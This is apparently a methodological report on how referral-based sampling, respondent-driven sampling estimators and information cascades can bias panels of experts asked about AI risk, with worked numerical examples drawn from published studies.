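Keller and her co-authors could also compare opinions, because some of the US-based experts had signed one of two open letters about China policy in 2019. Their list included 43 signatories of the conciliatory letter and nine of the hawkish one. Two of the nine hawks had no nomination link to anyone else in the United States, and the other seven formed a tight cluster with few links to the rest. Sixteen people named a hawk, but only four of them worked in the United States, and one of those four was a hawk too. A short chain of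 nominations starting from a typical US-based expert could easily have missed this group. Some of the hawks' isolation may reflect their expertise rather than their views, since only one of the nine confirmed being an expert on contemporary Chinese politics.

Willingness to take part also varied by region. Of the experts whom Keller and colleagues contacted, 41.4% in Taiwan completed the survey, compared with 16.5% in mainland China. A twofold difference in acceptance, like the one in the refusal example, is therefore realistic between regions, but nobody has measured whether one exists between people with high and low estimates of AI risk.

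A few early participants can shape a large part of a panel. Leifeld and Fisher (2017), in *Membership Nominations in International Scientific Assessments*, reconstructed who had nominated whom for the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a UN-supported review of the world's ecosystems. Of the 633 people in their network, 164 owed their place directly or indirectly to one co-chair. The co-chair had nominated the director, whose own nominations led to 100 people. The next most influential nominator's nominations led to 25.

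Leifeld and Fisher also estimated what made a nomination more likely when other factors were equal. Sharing an employer or university multiplied the odds by about 24, sharing a nationality by about 5, and sharing an area of expertise by less than 2. Many nominations can still go to outsiders, because these ratios apply to each possible nominee and most experts have far more colleagues outside their institution than inside it. Leifeld and Fisher point out that a shared employer may also indicate shared research interests.

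The members of the Assessment were choosing co-authors for a report and were not asked for probabilities. AI experts probably also tend to name people who share their employer, because people in any field know their colleagues best, but the size of the effect may differ.

Some evidence links AI experts' opinions to their employers. Participants told Field et al. that colleagues with similar affiliations tend to think alike. Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. A referral chain that starts inside one company could therefore gather several people with similar views.

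### How AI interview studies recruited

Field and colleagues found ten participants through networks and referral, seven through literature searches and eight through conference workshops. The first group included contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers, so referral itself probably supplied fewer than ten. About 14% of the people they invited agreed to an interview.

Twenty of the 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Even if all ten people from the network route were among those twenty, ten of the other fifteen, or 67%, said the same. So referral alone cannot account for the majority. The literature search may also have favoured this view, because its terms included "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and people who write about those ideas are more likely than other researchers to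 think them important. Field and colleagues did, though, contact authors who had criticised the ideas as well as authors who had defended them.

The wording of the referral request could bias the sample in two ways. Asking for people who have thought deeply about the subject probably favours concerned experts, as the higher median among such respondents in AI Impacts' 2023 survey suggests. Asking for people who disagree can overcorrect for homophily. If every expert in the model named someone from the other group, half of a six-person chain would be concerned and the average estimate would be 11%, whichever group the first expert came from. That panel would suit an interviewer who wants to hear both sides, but its average would overestimate the risk that experts as a whole believe in.

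Asking for less obvious experts can also have less effect than researchers hope. Keller and colleagues added a question asking for experts whom others were less likely to mention. Women made up 31.5% of the people named in reply, compared with 25.7% of the whole list.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) drew on a narrower population. McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts for FAR AI, a safety research organisation, and aimed for a range of opinions, backgrounds and seniority among people he could easily reach. He acknowledged that everyone he had asked was at least somewhat persuaded that AI is an existential risk. Several participants criticised MIRI, a long-influential organisation in AI safety, but none of the MIRI staff he approached were available.

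Critics objected online that most of the 17 interviewees worked for leading AI companies or were close to Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. They thought this group was generally more optimistic than people at organisations such as MIRI. If so, the absence of MIRI staff may have lowered the average risk estimate relative to safety experts as a whole, while interviewing only safety experts may have raised it relative to AI researchers in general. One commenter questioned whether a "representative sample" of the field can be defined without first deciding whether to count everyone equally or weight people by influence. McLean did not claim that his sample was representative and told readers to take the results "appropriately lightly".

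For AI Impacts' *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, the organisers contacted researchers they knew or knew of. Everyone they interviewed was concerned about AI risk and worked at least part of the time on reducing it. The questions included the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. AI Impacts warns that these researchers have an incentive to read the evidence as stronger than it is, and that the interviews are not an unbiased review. The interviews can still show which arguments persuade concerned researchers, but readers could learn very little about AI researchers in general from an average of the interviewees' probabilities.

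Recruiting from a list avoids the chain of referrals, but people still choose whether to take part. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked how researchers in the field value studies with human participants, recruiting mainly from the attendees of one conference on safe and ethical AI. Of the 93 people who completed the survey, 17 gave follow-up interviews, and ten of those had done such studies or had related experience. Bo and her co-authors suspected that people already interested in the method were more likely to volunteer. In a study of AI risk, researchers who worry about catastrophe may likewise be more willing to take part.

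For a series of 97 interviews in early 2022, the interviewer selected 92 machine learning researchers from submissions to two large conferences and five more on informal recommendation. The recommended five had thought far more about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, than the others typically had. Five people are too few to measure the difference, but one would expect it when the recommendations come from people who work on the subject.

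### When nomination works better

Nomination is safer when it reaches most of a small population, because high coverage limits how wrong the average risk estimate can be. In a specialism of 60 people, with 20 in the model's concerned group and 40 in its less concerned group, a referral panel of 45 must have an average between 4% and 10%, whatever route the referrals took. A panel of six could have an average anywhere from 2% to 20%. *Peer Esteem Snowballing* (2009), a conference paper, applies methods for studying hidden populations to expert surveys. It concedes that the approach offers no robust measure of reliability, but argues that researchers can be confident of surveying a sizable share of a small group of experts.

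Asking experts to name other experts could work for a narrow topic, such as tests of whether AI can automate AI research, but it doesn't help with sampling the thousands of people who publish at the main AI conferences.

Another option is to let experts nominate people and have someone else choose among them. The British government's Technology Foresight Programme did this in the 1990s with a procedure called co-nomination, in which experts described their own expertise and named other experts. Luke Georghiou, who led the team that ran it, wrote in *Defining the tools for Foresight job* (Times Higher Education, 1995) that almost 1,400 people returned forms and supplied nearly 6,000 names. More than half of the programme's participants came through this route. A steering group then appointed the members of the programme's 15 panels and tried to cover the main interests. An AI survey could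 likewise use nominations to build a long list, then draw its sample from that list at random.

Nominations measure reputation, which may have little to do with skill at estimating risk. *Who is an expert for foresight?* (2020), a review of ways to identify experts, says that practitioners of applied foresight often take their experts' ability for granted.

### Experts on no public list

The strongest reason to use referral is that some experts cannot be found any other way. AI companies do not publish full staff lists, and a list of conference authors misses employees who do not publish. Those who do publish can still be hard to recruit, as industry researchers' low participation in AI Impacts' 2023 survey shows. An introduction from a colleague may persuade someone who would ignore a stranger's email. Field and colleagues interviewed seven current and four former researchers from frontier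 AI companies, but do not say how many came through referral.

These people may also know things that others do not. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear view on whether AI companies would keep models that can do AI research for internal use, half expected that they would. If that half is right, a survey of published authors will tend to miss the people who have seen the most capable systems.

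Mohammadi and colleagues point out, however, that even when a list of experts exists, interviewers often choose referral because experts are hard to reach. They compiled the names of 1,241 people who had reviewed grant applications for the European Research Council. They then drew a random sample from the list, balanced across review panels and roles, to guide 24 interviews. Survey organisers could sample AI conference authors in the same way and keep referral for company staff.

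The error from an incomplete list depends on how many experts it omits and how much their views differ from everyone else's. If a list leaves out a tenth of all experts, and their mean estimate is 10 percentage points above everyone else's, the average from the list will be one point too low. In the model, the average from a six-person referral chain that starts with a concerned expert is 5.9 points too high. A random sample from an imperfect list will therefore often measure average opinion better than a short referral chain. For a forecast, a few interviews with the missing tenth could be more useful than their small share of the field would imply, because they may be the only people who have seen the relevant evidence.

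## Can respondent-driven sampling repair a referral panel?

Respondent-driven sampling (RDS) is designed to correct the advantage that referral gives to well-connected people. It does much less to correct the bias from seeds who differ from the rest of the population. Its estimates also vary far more from sample to sample than estimates from a random sample of the same size.

The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn introduced respondent-driven sampling in 1997 to study people who don't appear on any list. Researchers have since used it in more than 460 studies in 69 countries (Rohe, 2015, *Network driven sampling; a critical threshold for design effects*). Many of these studies estimate how common HIV is among drug users, sex workers and men who have sex with men. The main tests of its accuracy used simulations, school friendships and a group of Ugandan villages. The results may not apply to AI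 experts, who may know and refer one another differently.

### Seeds, coupons and degrees

Researchers typically start with three to twelve participants, called seeds. Each seed receives two or three numbered coupons to give to other members of the population. Anyone who returns a coupon can join the study and receives coupons in turn, and researchers use the coupon numbers to trace who recruited whom. Participants usually earn one payment for taking part and another for each person they recruit. They also report their degree, the number of eligible people they know.

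Limiting each participant's coupons stops one sociable person from filling the panel with their contacts, and it lengthens the chains, so the choice of seeds has less effect on who joins later. Participants also never have to give the researchers anyone's name.

In a survey of experts, a coded web link could replace the coupon. Wejnert and Heckathorn tried a version of this with university students, who recruited one another by email. Gile and Handcock (2010), in *Respondent-Driven Sampling*, report that the study reached 159 of about 13,000 students. Most of its confidence intervals contained the true values, although the students did not refer their contacts at random. Goel and Salganik (2010), in *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, judge the results less favorably. The estimates were generally within five percentage points of the truth, but that is a large error because most of the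 traits belonged to fewer than 10% of students.

### Weighting by degree

Imagine a chain in which each participant picks one contact at random and the same person can appear twice. After enough steps, each person's chance of being next is proportional to their degree, wherever the chain started. Forty people can lead the chain to someone with 40 contacts, but only ten can lead it to someone with ten. Dividing each answer by the participant's degree cancels this advantage. The result is the Volz-Heckathorn estimator:

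estimate = sum(y/d) / sum(1/d)

Here y is a participant's answer and d is the degree they report. Suppose five experts give these estimates of a risk:

| Answer | Reported degree | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 6% |
| 20% | 40 | 9% |
| 10% | 20 | 17% |
| 5% | 10 | 34% |
| 2% | 10 | 34% |

The plain mean is 13.4%. The top of the formula is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 2.2 and the bottom is about 0.292, so the weighted mean is 7.5%. The two least connected experts carry more than two thirds of the weight, so the result depends heavily on how accurately they count their contacts. If the last expert reports 40 contacts instead of 10, the weighted mean rises to 9.5%.

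The weights correct the bias when the concerned experts in the two-group model know twice as many colleagues as the others. A long chain then averages 11%, but halving the weight of each concerned expert brings the average back to the true 8%. In the original version of the model, everyone knows the same number of colleagues, so the weights change nothing, and a six-person chain that starts with a concerned expert still averages 13.9%.

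### What has to be true

Gile and Handcock list the conditions under which the Volz-Heckathorn estimator is valid, and Goel and Salganik add others about who takes part and who recruits.

| Condition | What goes wrong if it fails |
|---|---|
| A path of contacts links every member of the population | The chain cannot reach some groups at all |
| Chains are long, and homophily is weak enough for their length | The sample keeps too many people like the seeds |
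| Every tie is mutual | Degree no longer matches the chance of recruitment |
| Participants report their degree accurately | Some answers get the wrong weight |
| Participants choose at random among their eligible contacts | The kinds of people they prefer are too common in the sample |
| Everyone who receives a coupon takes part | Groups that tend to refuse are too rare |
| The number of people someone recruits does not depend on their traits | Contacts of the most active recruiters are too common |
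| The sample is a small part of the population | The weights penalise well-connected people too heavily |

Real studies also depart from the imagined chain by design, because participants can recruit several people and nobody can join twice.

### Using referral rates between groups

An older formula, the Salganik-Heckathorn estimator, uses the record of who recruited whom. If all ties are mutual, the number of ties from group A to group B must equal the number from B to A. Let dA and dB be the groups' average degrees, cAB the share of A's referrals that go to B, and cBA the share of B's referrals that go to A. Group A's share of the population is then

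(dB × cBA) / (dA × cAB + dB × cBA).

In the two-group model, both groups have the same degree. Concerned experts make 20% of their referrals to the other group, and the others make 10% of theirs to concerned experts. The formula then gives the share of concerned experts as 0.1/(0.2 + 0.1), or one third, which is correct. A researcher who knew the exact referral rates would get the right average of 8% from any seed.

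A six-person chain contains only five referrals, too few to estimate those rates. In 41% of six-person chains that start with a concerned expert, the less concerned experts make no referrals, so the researcher has no data on whom that group names. In another 44%, less concerned experts make referrals but never to a concerned colleague. The formula then puts the concerned share at zero and the average risk at 2%, even though the first expert was concerned. The remaining 15% of chains give other results.

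Gile and Handcock found the Volz-Heckathorn estimator more accurate than the estimator based on referral rates in almost all their simulations. It also works directly on experts' percentage estimates of risk, while an analyst using referral rates must first choose the percentage at which an expert counts as "concerned".

### When the population is small

Degree weights can make the average risk estimate less accurate when a panel includes most of a small field. Suppose all 60 members of a specialism take part, and the 20 concerned members know twice as many colleagues as the other 40. The unweighted mean of 8% is correct. Weighting by degree cuts the concerned share from a third to a fifth and the average to 5.6%. The weights correct for well-connected members' higher chance of being recruited, but that difference disappears once everyone is in the sample.

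Gile and Handcock saw the same error in simulations where people with the trait of interest had three times as many contacts as people without it. When the sample covered 95% of the population, every estimate was less than half the true value.

Gile (2010), in *Improved Inference for Respondent-Driven Sampling Data with Application to HIV Prevalence Estimation*, proposed an estimator for this case. It treats recruitment as successive sampling, a series of draws in which each person can be picked only once and the chance of being next is proportional to degree among those who remain. The calculation has four stages:

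1. Start with weights based on degree, and use them to estimate how many people of each degree the population contains.
2. Simulate the series of draws many times from that population. Gile recommends at least 2,000 simulated samples.
3. Count how often people of each degree enter the simulated samples, and use these frequencies to revise the estimated population.
4. Repeat the simulation and revision about three times, then divide each answer by the final chance of inclusion.

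Gile's estimator gives the plain mean for a complete sample and the Volz-Heckathorn estimate for a very large population. The analyst has to know the size of the population, which is easier to find out for a narrow research topic than for "AI experts". The estimator also does not correct the bias from the choice of seeds.

### How large the errors are in simulations

Gile and Handcock simulated 1,000 networks for each set of conditions. Each network usually had 1,000 people, with an average of seven contacts each. A fifth of them had a trait representing infection, and each sample contained 500 people. In the standard networks, two infected people were five times as likely to be connected as an infected and an uninfected person. Raising that ratio to 13 multiplied the variance of the estimate by 3.5, even when seeds were chosen independently of infection.

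When every seed was infected, the estimates were too high, and stronger homophily made this bias much larger. Longer chains reduced it. Samples grown from six seeds over six steps had less bias than samples of the same size grown from 20 seeds over four steps. But Gile notes that real studies often have five steps or fewer.

One remedy is to discard the earliest participants, who resemble the seeds most. In the simulations, leaving out the seeds and the first step removed nearly all the bias. Leaving out the second step as well created a bias in the opposite direction, because the discarded people included much of the infected group and could not join again. A researcher who didn't know the true answer could not tell how many steps to drop.

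Goel and Salganik tested the method under much more favorable conditions. They simulated it on 85 real networks, one of 4,430 people at high risk of HIV in Colorado Springs and 84 of friendships in American schools, and drew 10,000 samples of 500 people from each. In the simulations, participants chose contacts at random, everyone invited took part, and everyone accurately reported how many contacts they had.

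The estimates were almost exactly right on average, but those from individual samples were often far off. The median design effect was 11.0 in Colorado Springs and 5.9 in the schools, so a sample of 500 was about as precise as a simple random sample of 45 people in Colorado Springs or 85 in the schools. When Goel and Salganik counted only friendships that both students had reported, the median design effect in the schools rose to 18.9.

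If a design effect of 5.9 applied to a panel of 40 AI experts, their average answer would be about as precise as the average of seven independent answers. If their answers on extinction varied as much as those in Grace and colleagues' survey, the standard error of the mean would be about 9 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for 40 independent answers. The design effect for AI experts could be higher or lower, since it depends on how strongly their views cluster and how the panel's referrals are structured.

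The usual confidence intervals greatly understated this uncertainty. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time typically did so 52% of the time in Colorado Springs and 62% of the time in the schools.

Verdery, Mouw and colleagues (2015), in *Network Structure and Biased Variance Estimation in Respondent Driven Sampling*, trace part of the problem to an assumption behind the confidence intervals, that a recruit's trait depends only on the recruiter's value for that trait. The assumption failed in all 215 school and university networks they examined. Yet most samples they simulated from those networks passed a test for it, so a researcher with one sample would usually not detect the failure. The assumption is doubtful for AI experts too, because an expert's employer or research field may affect whom they name as much as their view of the risk does.

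### When weighting makes a difference

Degree weights change an average only if degree is related to the answer. For most traits in Goel and Salganik's networks, the relation was weak and the weighted estimate was about as accurate as the plain mean. Weighting clearly helped for three traits in Colorado Springs (dealing drugs, sex work and unemployment) whose correlations with degree were 0.25 to 0.31. *Bias-Variance and Breadth-Depth Tradeoffs in Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2012) reports that the plain mean did better in many simulated settings.

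If highly cited authors know more colleagues, citation counts can roughly indicate whether well-connected AI experts answer differently. In Grace and colleagues' survey, authors with over 1,000 citations answered much as everyone else did, so weights based on citations would barely change the average. But people who had thought a lot about the subject gave a higher median for extinction, and they may also know more of the people eligible for a survey on AI risk, in which case degree weights could matter.

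### A test against a known population

McCreesh, Frost and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of Respondent-Driven Sampling*, compared an RDS field survey with records of the whole population. They studied 2,402 male heads of household in 25 Ugandan villages and already knew the age, tribe, religion and socioeconomic status of nearly all of them. Starting from ten seeds, they built a sample of 927 men in 54 days. Each man could earn soap, salt or school books worth about a dollar for taking part, and the same for each man he recruited.

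The unweighted sample resembled the population in most respects, but weighting usually made the estimates less accurate. Only 31% to 37% of the weighted estimates were closer to the truth than the unweighted figures, depending on the estimator and on whether McCreesh and colleagues used the full sample or the first 250 men. Between 50% and 74% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value.

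The largest errors had little to do with degree. Men under 30 made up 22% of the population but 14% of the sample, and weighting left their share at 13% or 14%. Interviews suggested that young unmarried men were missed because villagers did not regard them as heads of household, although the researchers' definition included them. Men of high socioeconomic status were also underrepresented, probably because the rewards meant less to them. Degree weights could not correct these shortfalls because neither group knew markedly fewer people than others did.

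Participants also seem to have recruited beyond the contacts they had described, since only 30% of recruits were among the people their recruiter had named at his first interview. Either many ties were one-sided or the men's lists of contacts were incomplete, and either problem would undermine the weights.

Asking recruiters more questions can correct some of the bias. McCreesh, Copas and colleagues (2013), in *Respondent Driven Sampling*, asked the men about everyone they had offered coupons to, including those who never came for an interview. Weighting by age and socioeconomic status to account for who came and who didn't reduced the typical error for socioeconomic status by 38%, but had little effect for age, sexual activity or HIV status. An AI survey could ask recruiters where the colleagues who declined work, but the recruiters may not know those colleagues' views on extinction.

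This was a single survey, and the villagers are very unlike AI researchers. They were also an easy case for respondent-driven sampling, since at least 73% of them belonged to one connected network and they had no reason to hide.

### Why a larger panel may add little

Similarity between two participants fades with each link between them, but when each participant recruits several others, a panel can grow quickly while its members stay only a few links apart. If everyone recruits two people, for example, one more round of recruitment roughly doubles the panel.

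Rohe found that the design effect keeps growing as the panel grows if m is greater than 1/λ², where m is the average number of people each participant recruits and λ measures how much of a group difference survives each recruitment step. In the two-group model λ is 0.7, so the threshold is 2.04. Two recruits each is just below it, and three is above.

Halving the standard error of a random sample takes four times as many people. In a referral sample where each person recruits three others and λ is 0.7, it takes more than eight times as many. It takes about 30 times as many if λ is 0.8, which is its value for two equally large groups whose members make 90% of their referrals within their own group. Rohe proved the result for samples in which people can appear more than once, and he found the same pattern in simulations where nobody could appear twice.

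The number of recruits per person matters even below the threshold. The next table shows how many independent answers each panel would be equivalent to, based on Rohe's variance formula for the two-group model with a randomly chosen seed.

| People in the panel | One recruit each | Two recruits each |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 31 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 63 | 11.6 | 6.3 |
| 127 | 22.9 | 10.3 |

A single long chain yields more information per person, but it ends as soon as one participant fails to recruit anyone. Researchers give each participant several coupons to guard against this.

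### Newer estimators

Better analysis can recover some of the lost precision. Roch and Rohe (2017), in *Generalized least squares can overcome the critical threshold in respondent-driven sampling*, choose weights that account for correlations between participants. In theory, the variance then falls in inverse proportion to panel size, even beyond Rohe's threshold. In simulations on real social networks, their method often reduced the error drastically and rarely increased it.

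Other methods address the choice of seeds. In *Network Model-Assisted Inference from Respondent-Driven Sampling Data* (2011), Gile and Handcock estimate the strength of homophily from the sample, simulate networks with that homophily, and then simulate recruitment from seeds like the real ones. The simulations show how much the seeds favoured each group, so the weights can correct for it. The analyst needs the population size and, ideally, the number of contacts each participant has in each group. An AI expert would have to report how many colleagues put the risk above, for example, 10%, and many experts could only guess. Where participants don't know, the researchers can estimate the numbers from the record of who referred whom, but a short chain provides few referrals.

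*Partially Directed Configuration Model with Homophily and Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2025) extends the approach to networks in which some ties run only one way. It also describes a 2019 estimator that Fellows presented as robust to biased seeds and short chains. *Inference from multivariate differential recruitment in respondent-driven sampling data* (2026) models recruitment that depends on several traits at once and applies the model to Venezuelans living in Santiago, Chile. These methods address weaknesses of RDS, but none can recover the views of a group that the chain never reached.

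### Would it work for AI experts?

The interview studies by Field and colleagues, McLean and AI Impacts did not use RDS, so they lack the network degrees and referral records that these estimators require.

The first difficulty could be keeping recruitment going. If every participant passed on three coupons and 14% of the recipients joined, the acceptance rate in Field and colleagues' interviews, the average participant would recruit 0.42 people. Ten seeds would then produce a panel of about 17, seeds included, before recruitment stopped. With three coupons each, a panel can sustain itself only if more than a third of recipients join. Acceptance might be higher if the invitations came from colleagues rather than strangers and were for a short online survey rather than an interview. But in Keller and colleagues' survey of experts on China, the completion rate was above a third in Taiwan and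 well below it in mainland China, so recruitment could continue in some groups but stop in others.

Eligibility is also vague. Someone who receives coupons for "experts on AI risk" may not think of a colleague who dismisses the subject, much as the Ugandan villagers did not think of young unmarried men. Sceptics would then be missing from the sample even if nobody meant to exclude them. A precise rule, such as having published at one of six named conferences, would prevent this. But researchers who can state such a rule can usually list everyone who meets it and draw a random sample, which is simpler and more accurate.

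Thousands of researchers could name a well-known laboratory head who has never heard of most of them. If the head reports only mutual contacts, that person's answer will get too much weight. Suppose that in the five-person example, the expert who answered 30% has 60 mutual contacts, but 600 people would name her. Using 600 instead of 60 as her degree lowers the weighted mean from 7.5% to 6.3%. Coupons reduce this problem if participants may give them only to people they know personally.

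Expert studies usually ask for selective referrals on purpose, as Field and colleagues did. This is sensible for collecting arguments, but it breaks the condition that participants choose colleagues at random. Even a mild preference can matter. If every participant in the two-group model were 20% more likely to pick any given concerned colleague than any given less concerned one, even a very long chain would average 9.3% instead of 8%. Neither degree weights nor observed referral rates would correct this. Researchers could avoid it by asking each participant to list all their eligible colleagues and then drawing names at random, but this would give up the privacy that coupons provide.

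RDS looks most useful for reaching AI company staff who aren't on any public list. Employment is a clear test of eligibility, and colleagues at the same company mostly know each other. Coupons would also let them recruit one another without giving names to outsiders.

Companies may have few ties to each other, which can distort other estimates as well as comparisons between companies. Goel and Salganik (2009) point out that few ties between racial groups can make estimates of the proportions of men and women less reliable. Gile and Handcock advise researchers to sample such groups separately, and to combine the results if they know the groups' sizes. For AI companies, that would mean running a separate referral chain in each one and roughly counting its research staff.

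## Do later respondents follow earlier ones?

Respondent-driven sampling addresses who joins a panel, but it cannot correct for what members hear about one another's answers before giving their own. In experiments, later respondents move toward earlier answers, though often by less than the evidence would justify. Even modest copying gives the first people in a chain of interviews more than an equal influence on the average. These experiments are only a rough guide to how AI experts behave, because the participants were students and internet users answering questions such as which urn a ball came from or how many sweets were in a jar.

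### How a cascade forms

In an information cascade, people ignore their own evidence and follow earlier choices. Economists often explain this with two urns. Urn A contains two red balls and one blue ball, and urn B contains one red and two blue. An experimenter tosses a coin to choose an urn and keeps the result secret. Each person in turn then draws a ball from that urn, looks at it in private, puts it back and tells the group which urn they think it came from.

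Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out what happens if everyone reasons correctly. With these urns, the steps are as follows:

1. The first person announces A after a red ball and B after a blue one, so everyone can tell which colour she drew. Suppose she announces A.
2. If the second person also draws red, he announces A. If he draws blue, the two balls cancel out and he tosses a coin.
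3. Suppose he announces A too. The first announcement doubled the odds of A, but the second multiplies them by only 1.25, because he may have drawn blue and tossed a coin. If the third person now draws blue, she halves the odds, which leaves 1.25 to 1 in favour of A. She announces A, although her own ball suggests B.
4. The fourth person knows that the third would have announced A with either colour, so he learns nothing from her. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

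After ten people, the chance that a cascade has begun is more than 99.9%. Bikhchandani and colleagues' formulas imply that 29% of long sequences end in a cascade on the wrong urn. If 21 people each wrote down a guess without hearing the others, the majority would be wrong only 6% of the time.

Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model independently in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992). In his example, 100 people choose between two neighbouring restaurants. Prior opinion slightly favours restaurant A, but 99 of the 100 have private evidence that B is better. If the one person with evidence for A chooses first, everyone ends up at A.

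Cascades also break easily, because they rest on little evidence. After two announcements of A, the odds in favor of A are 2.5 to 1, and they stay there even if fifty more people announce A. If the experimenter then draws one blue ball in public, the odds fall to 1.25 to 1. The next person to draw blue will announce B, and people's announcements will again depend on their own draws.

### Whether people really ignore their own evidence

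Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran the urn task with paid students for *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early announcements made one possible. But a run of matching announcements can have other causes. In *Informational cascades in the laboratory* (1999), Huck and Oechssler tested whether correct reasoning produced the cascades and found little support for this. The simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better.

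People can also agree without ignoring their own information. Someone who announces A because her own ball was red extends the run of A's but is not copying anyone. *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory* (Kariv, 2004) reports an experiment that separated the two cases by asking participants for their beliefs as well as their choices. An AI survey that asks for probabilities collects similar information.

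The broadest evidence comes from *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010), a combined analysis of 13 experiments. When players would have earned more on average by following others against their own signal, most stuck with their signal. The average player gave it up only when the odds that it was wrong were higher than 2 to 1, although doing so would have raised average earnings at any odds above 1 to 1. When following others was the better choice, players earned 53% of what they could have, which Weizsäcker describes as only slightly more than they would have earned by choosing at random.

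In the urn example, the third person's odds are 1.25 to 1, so the average player in her place would have announced B and not started the cascade. If the second person always followed his own ball when the evidence was tied, the third person's odds would be 2 to 1, exactly at the threshold.

In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on Weizsäcker's paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) argue that the paper's test could make players look irrational when they were not, because Weizsäcker estimated from the data how reliable the signals were, although the experimenters had told the players the true figure. This objection concerns how far behaviour departs from perfect reasoning, and it gives no reason to think that people copy blindly.

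If AI experts also hold on to their own views, their answers will stay closer to their private estimates. That helps if the goal is to record what experts think, but it may make a forecast less accurate.

### What a probability reveals

People can reveal everything they know about which urn is in use by reporting a probability, whereas simply choosing an urn hides most of it. Suppose the first person draws red and reports a 67% chance of urn A. The second person will report 80% after another red ball and 50% after a blue one, so everyone can tell which colour he drew. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare people who see only earlier actions with people who see the evidence behind them. In the second case, a long enough run of contrary signals always reverses a mistaken consensus. A full cascade therefore cannot form if people report exact probabilities and reason correctly.

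However, experts do not report exact probabilities. An expert whose evidence moves her from 5% to 6% will probably still say 5%, so the next person will learn nothing from the change.

Experts may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the first two people draw red and report 67% and 80%, and the third draws blue. His correct answer is 67%, because the second report already reflects the first ball. If he treats the two reports as separate evidence, he multiplies odds of 2, 4 and 1/2 to get 4, and reports 80%. An AI expert can easily make the same mistake, because two colleagues who both say 20% may have formed that view in the same conversation.

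The average answer can depend on the order in which people speak, even if everyone reasons perfectly. Suppose four people draw two red balls and two blue ones. If the red balls come first, their reports are 67%, 80%, 67% and 50%, with an average of 66%. If the blue balls come first, the average is 34%. In either order, their private estimates would average 50%, and the last report is also 50%. A forecaster should therefore use the last report, because the average counts the early balls several times.

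### Votes cast one after another

Some AI surveys ask for a choice instead of a number, for example whether governments should slow AI development. Vincenz Frey and Arnout van de Rijt studied choices made in sequence in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (2021). Groups of 10 to 14 people answered 30 questions with two options each, according to EUI's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020). Participants in only one of the two conditions could see how often earlier members of their group had chosen each option.

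On 25 of the questions, most people who answered alone were right. Frey and van de Rijt report in *Appendix to "Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd"* that participants who could not see earlier votes produced a correct majority in 179 of 200 cases (90%), compared with 160 (80%) for participants who could. Those who could not see earlier votes did at least as well in all eight sessions.

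Individual votes nevertheless became more accurate on average, because copying early voters who were right corrected some people who would otherwise have been wrong. The group's verdict became less reliable because copying early voters who were wrong could turn a correct majority into a wrong one.

Earlier votes strongly influenced later ones. In the laboratory, a rise of 20 percentage points in the share of earlier voters who were right roughly doubled the odds that the next person would be right, holding the question's difficulty constant. In online groups of 100, the same rise multiplied the odds by about 1.6 among the first 50 voters and 2.1 among the last 50. People seem to give a majority more weight when more people have voted.

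In those larger groups, later voters eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but wrong majorities persisted on difficult ones. However, copying helped on some questions that most people get wrong alone, raising the share of 100-person groups with a correct majority on them from 9% to 30%. Online groups of 15 showed no such benefit. Frey and van de Rijt suggest that a few correct early votes may lead others to notice what they had missed. Nobody knows whether most experts, answering alone, are right about extinction from AI, so these results do not show whether copying would make their collective answer better or worse.

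In a larger experiment, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested the effect of a single vote on a news website where readers rated one another's comments. MIT News reported in 2013 that they had used 101,281 comments over five months and changed some of the ratings at random. A fake positive vote made the next reader 32% more likely to give a positive rating and raised the comment's eventual average rating by 25%. A fake negative vote attracted further negative votes, but other readers' positive votes more than offset these.

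Positive votes had this effect on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics or information technology. Duncan Watts, who was not involved in the study, suggested that positive and negative votes might have differed in effect because people on that site generally tend to vote positively. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that a high risk estimate would spread more easily than a low one. It is relevant to AI surveys mainly because random assignment rules out the possibility that the favoured comments were better.

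### Estimates revised after seeing other people's

In most experiments on numerical estimates, participants first estimate privately and then revise, so researchers can measure how much each person's answer changes. For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues recruited 144 students in Zurich and put them in groups of 12. The students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss police had registered in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. Between estimates they saw the group's average, everyone's answers or nothing. They earned money for accuracy and had no incentive to agree.

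Lorenz and colleagues found that when students saw other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the group's average did not become significantly more accurate. The correct answer also tended to lie further from the middle of the group's ranked estimates. The students nevertheless became more confident. A reader who took the narrower range as a measure of uncertainty would have been misled. These effects were weaker for easier questions and for more confident students. AI experts may be confident, but questions about extinction are hard.

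Convergence can make individual estimates more accurate without changing their average. Suppose the right answer is 7% and two experts say 2% and 10%, an average of 6%. If they move to 5% and 7%, the average is still 6%, but both estimates are closer to the right answer. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, notes that a later reanalysis of the Zurich data found this kind of improvement in individual accuracy.

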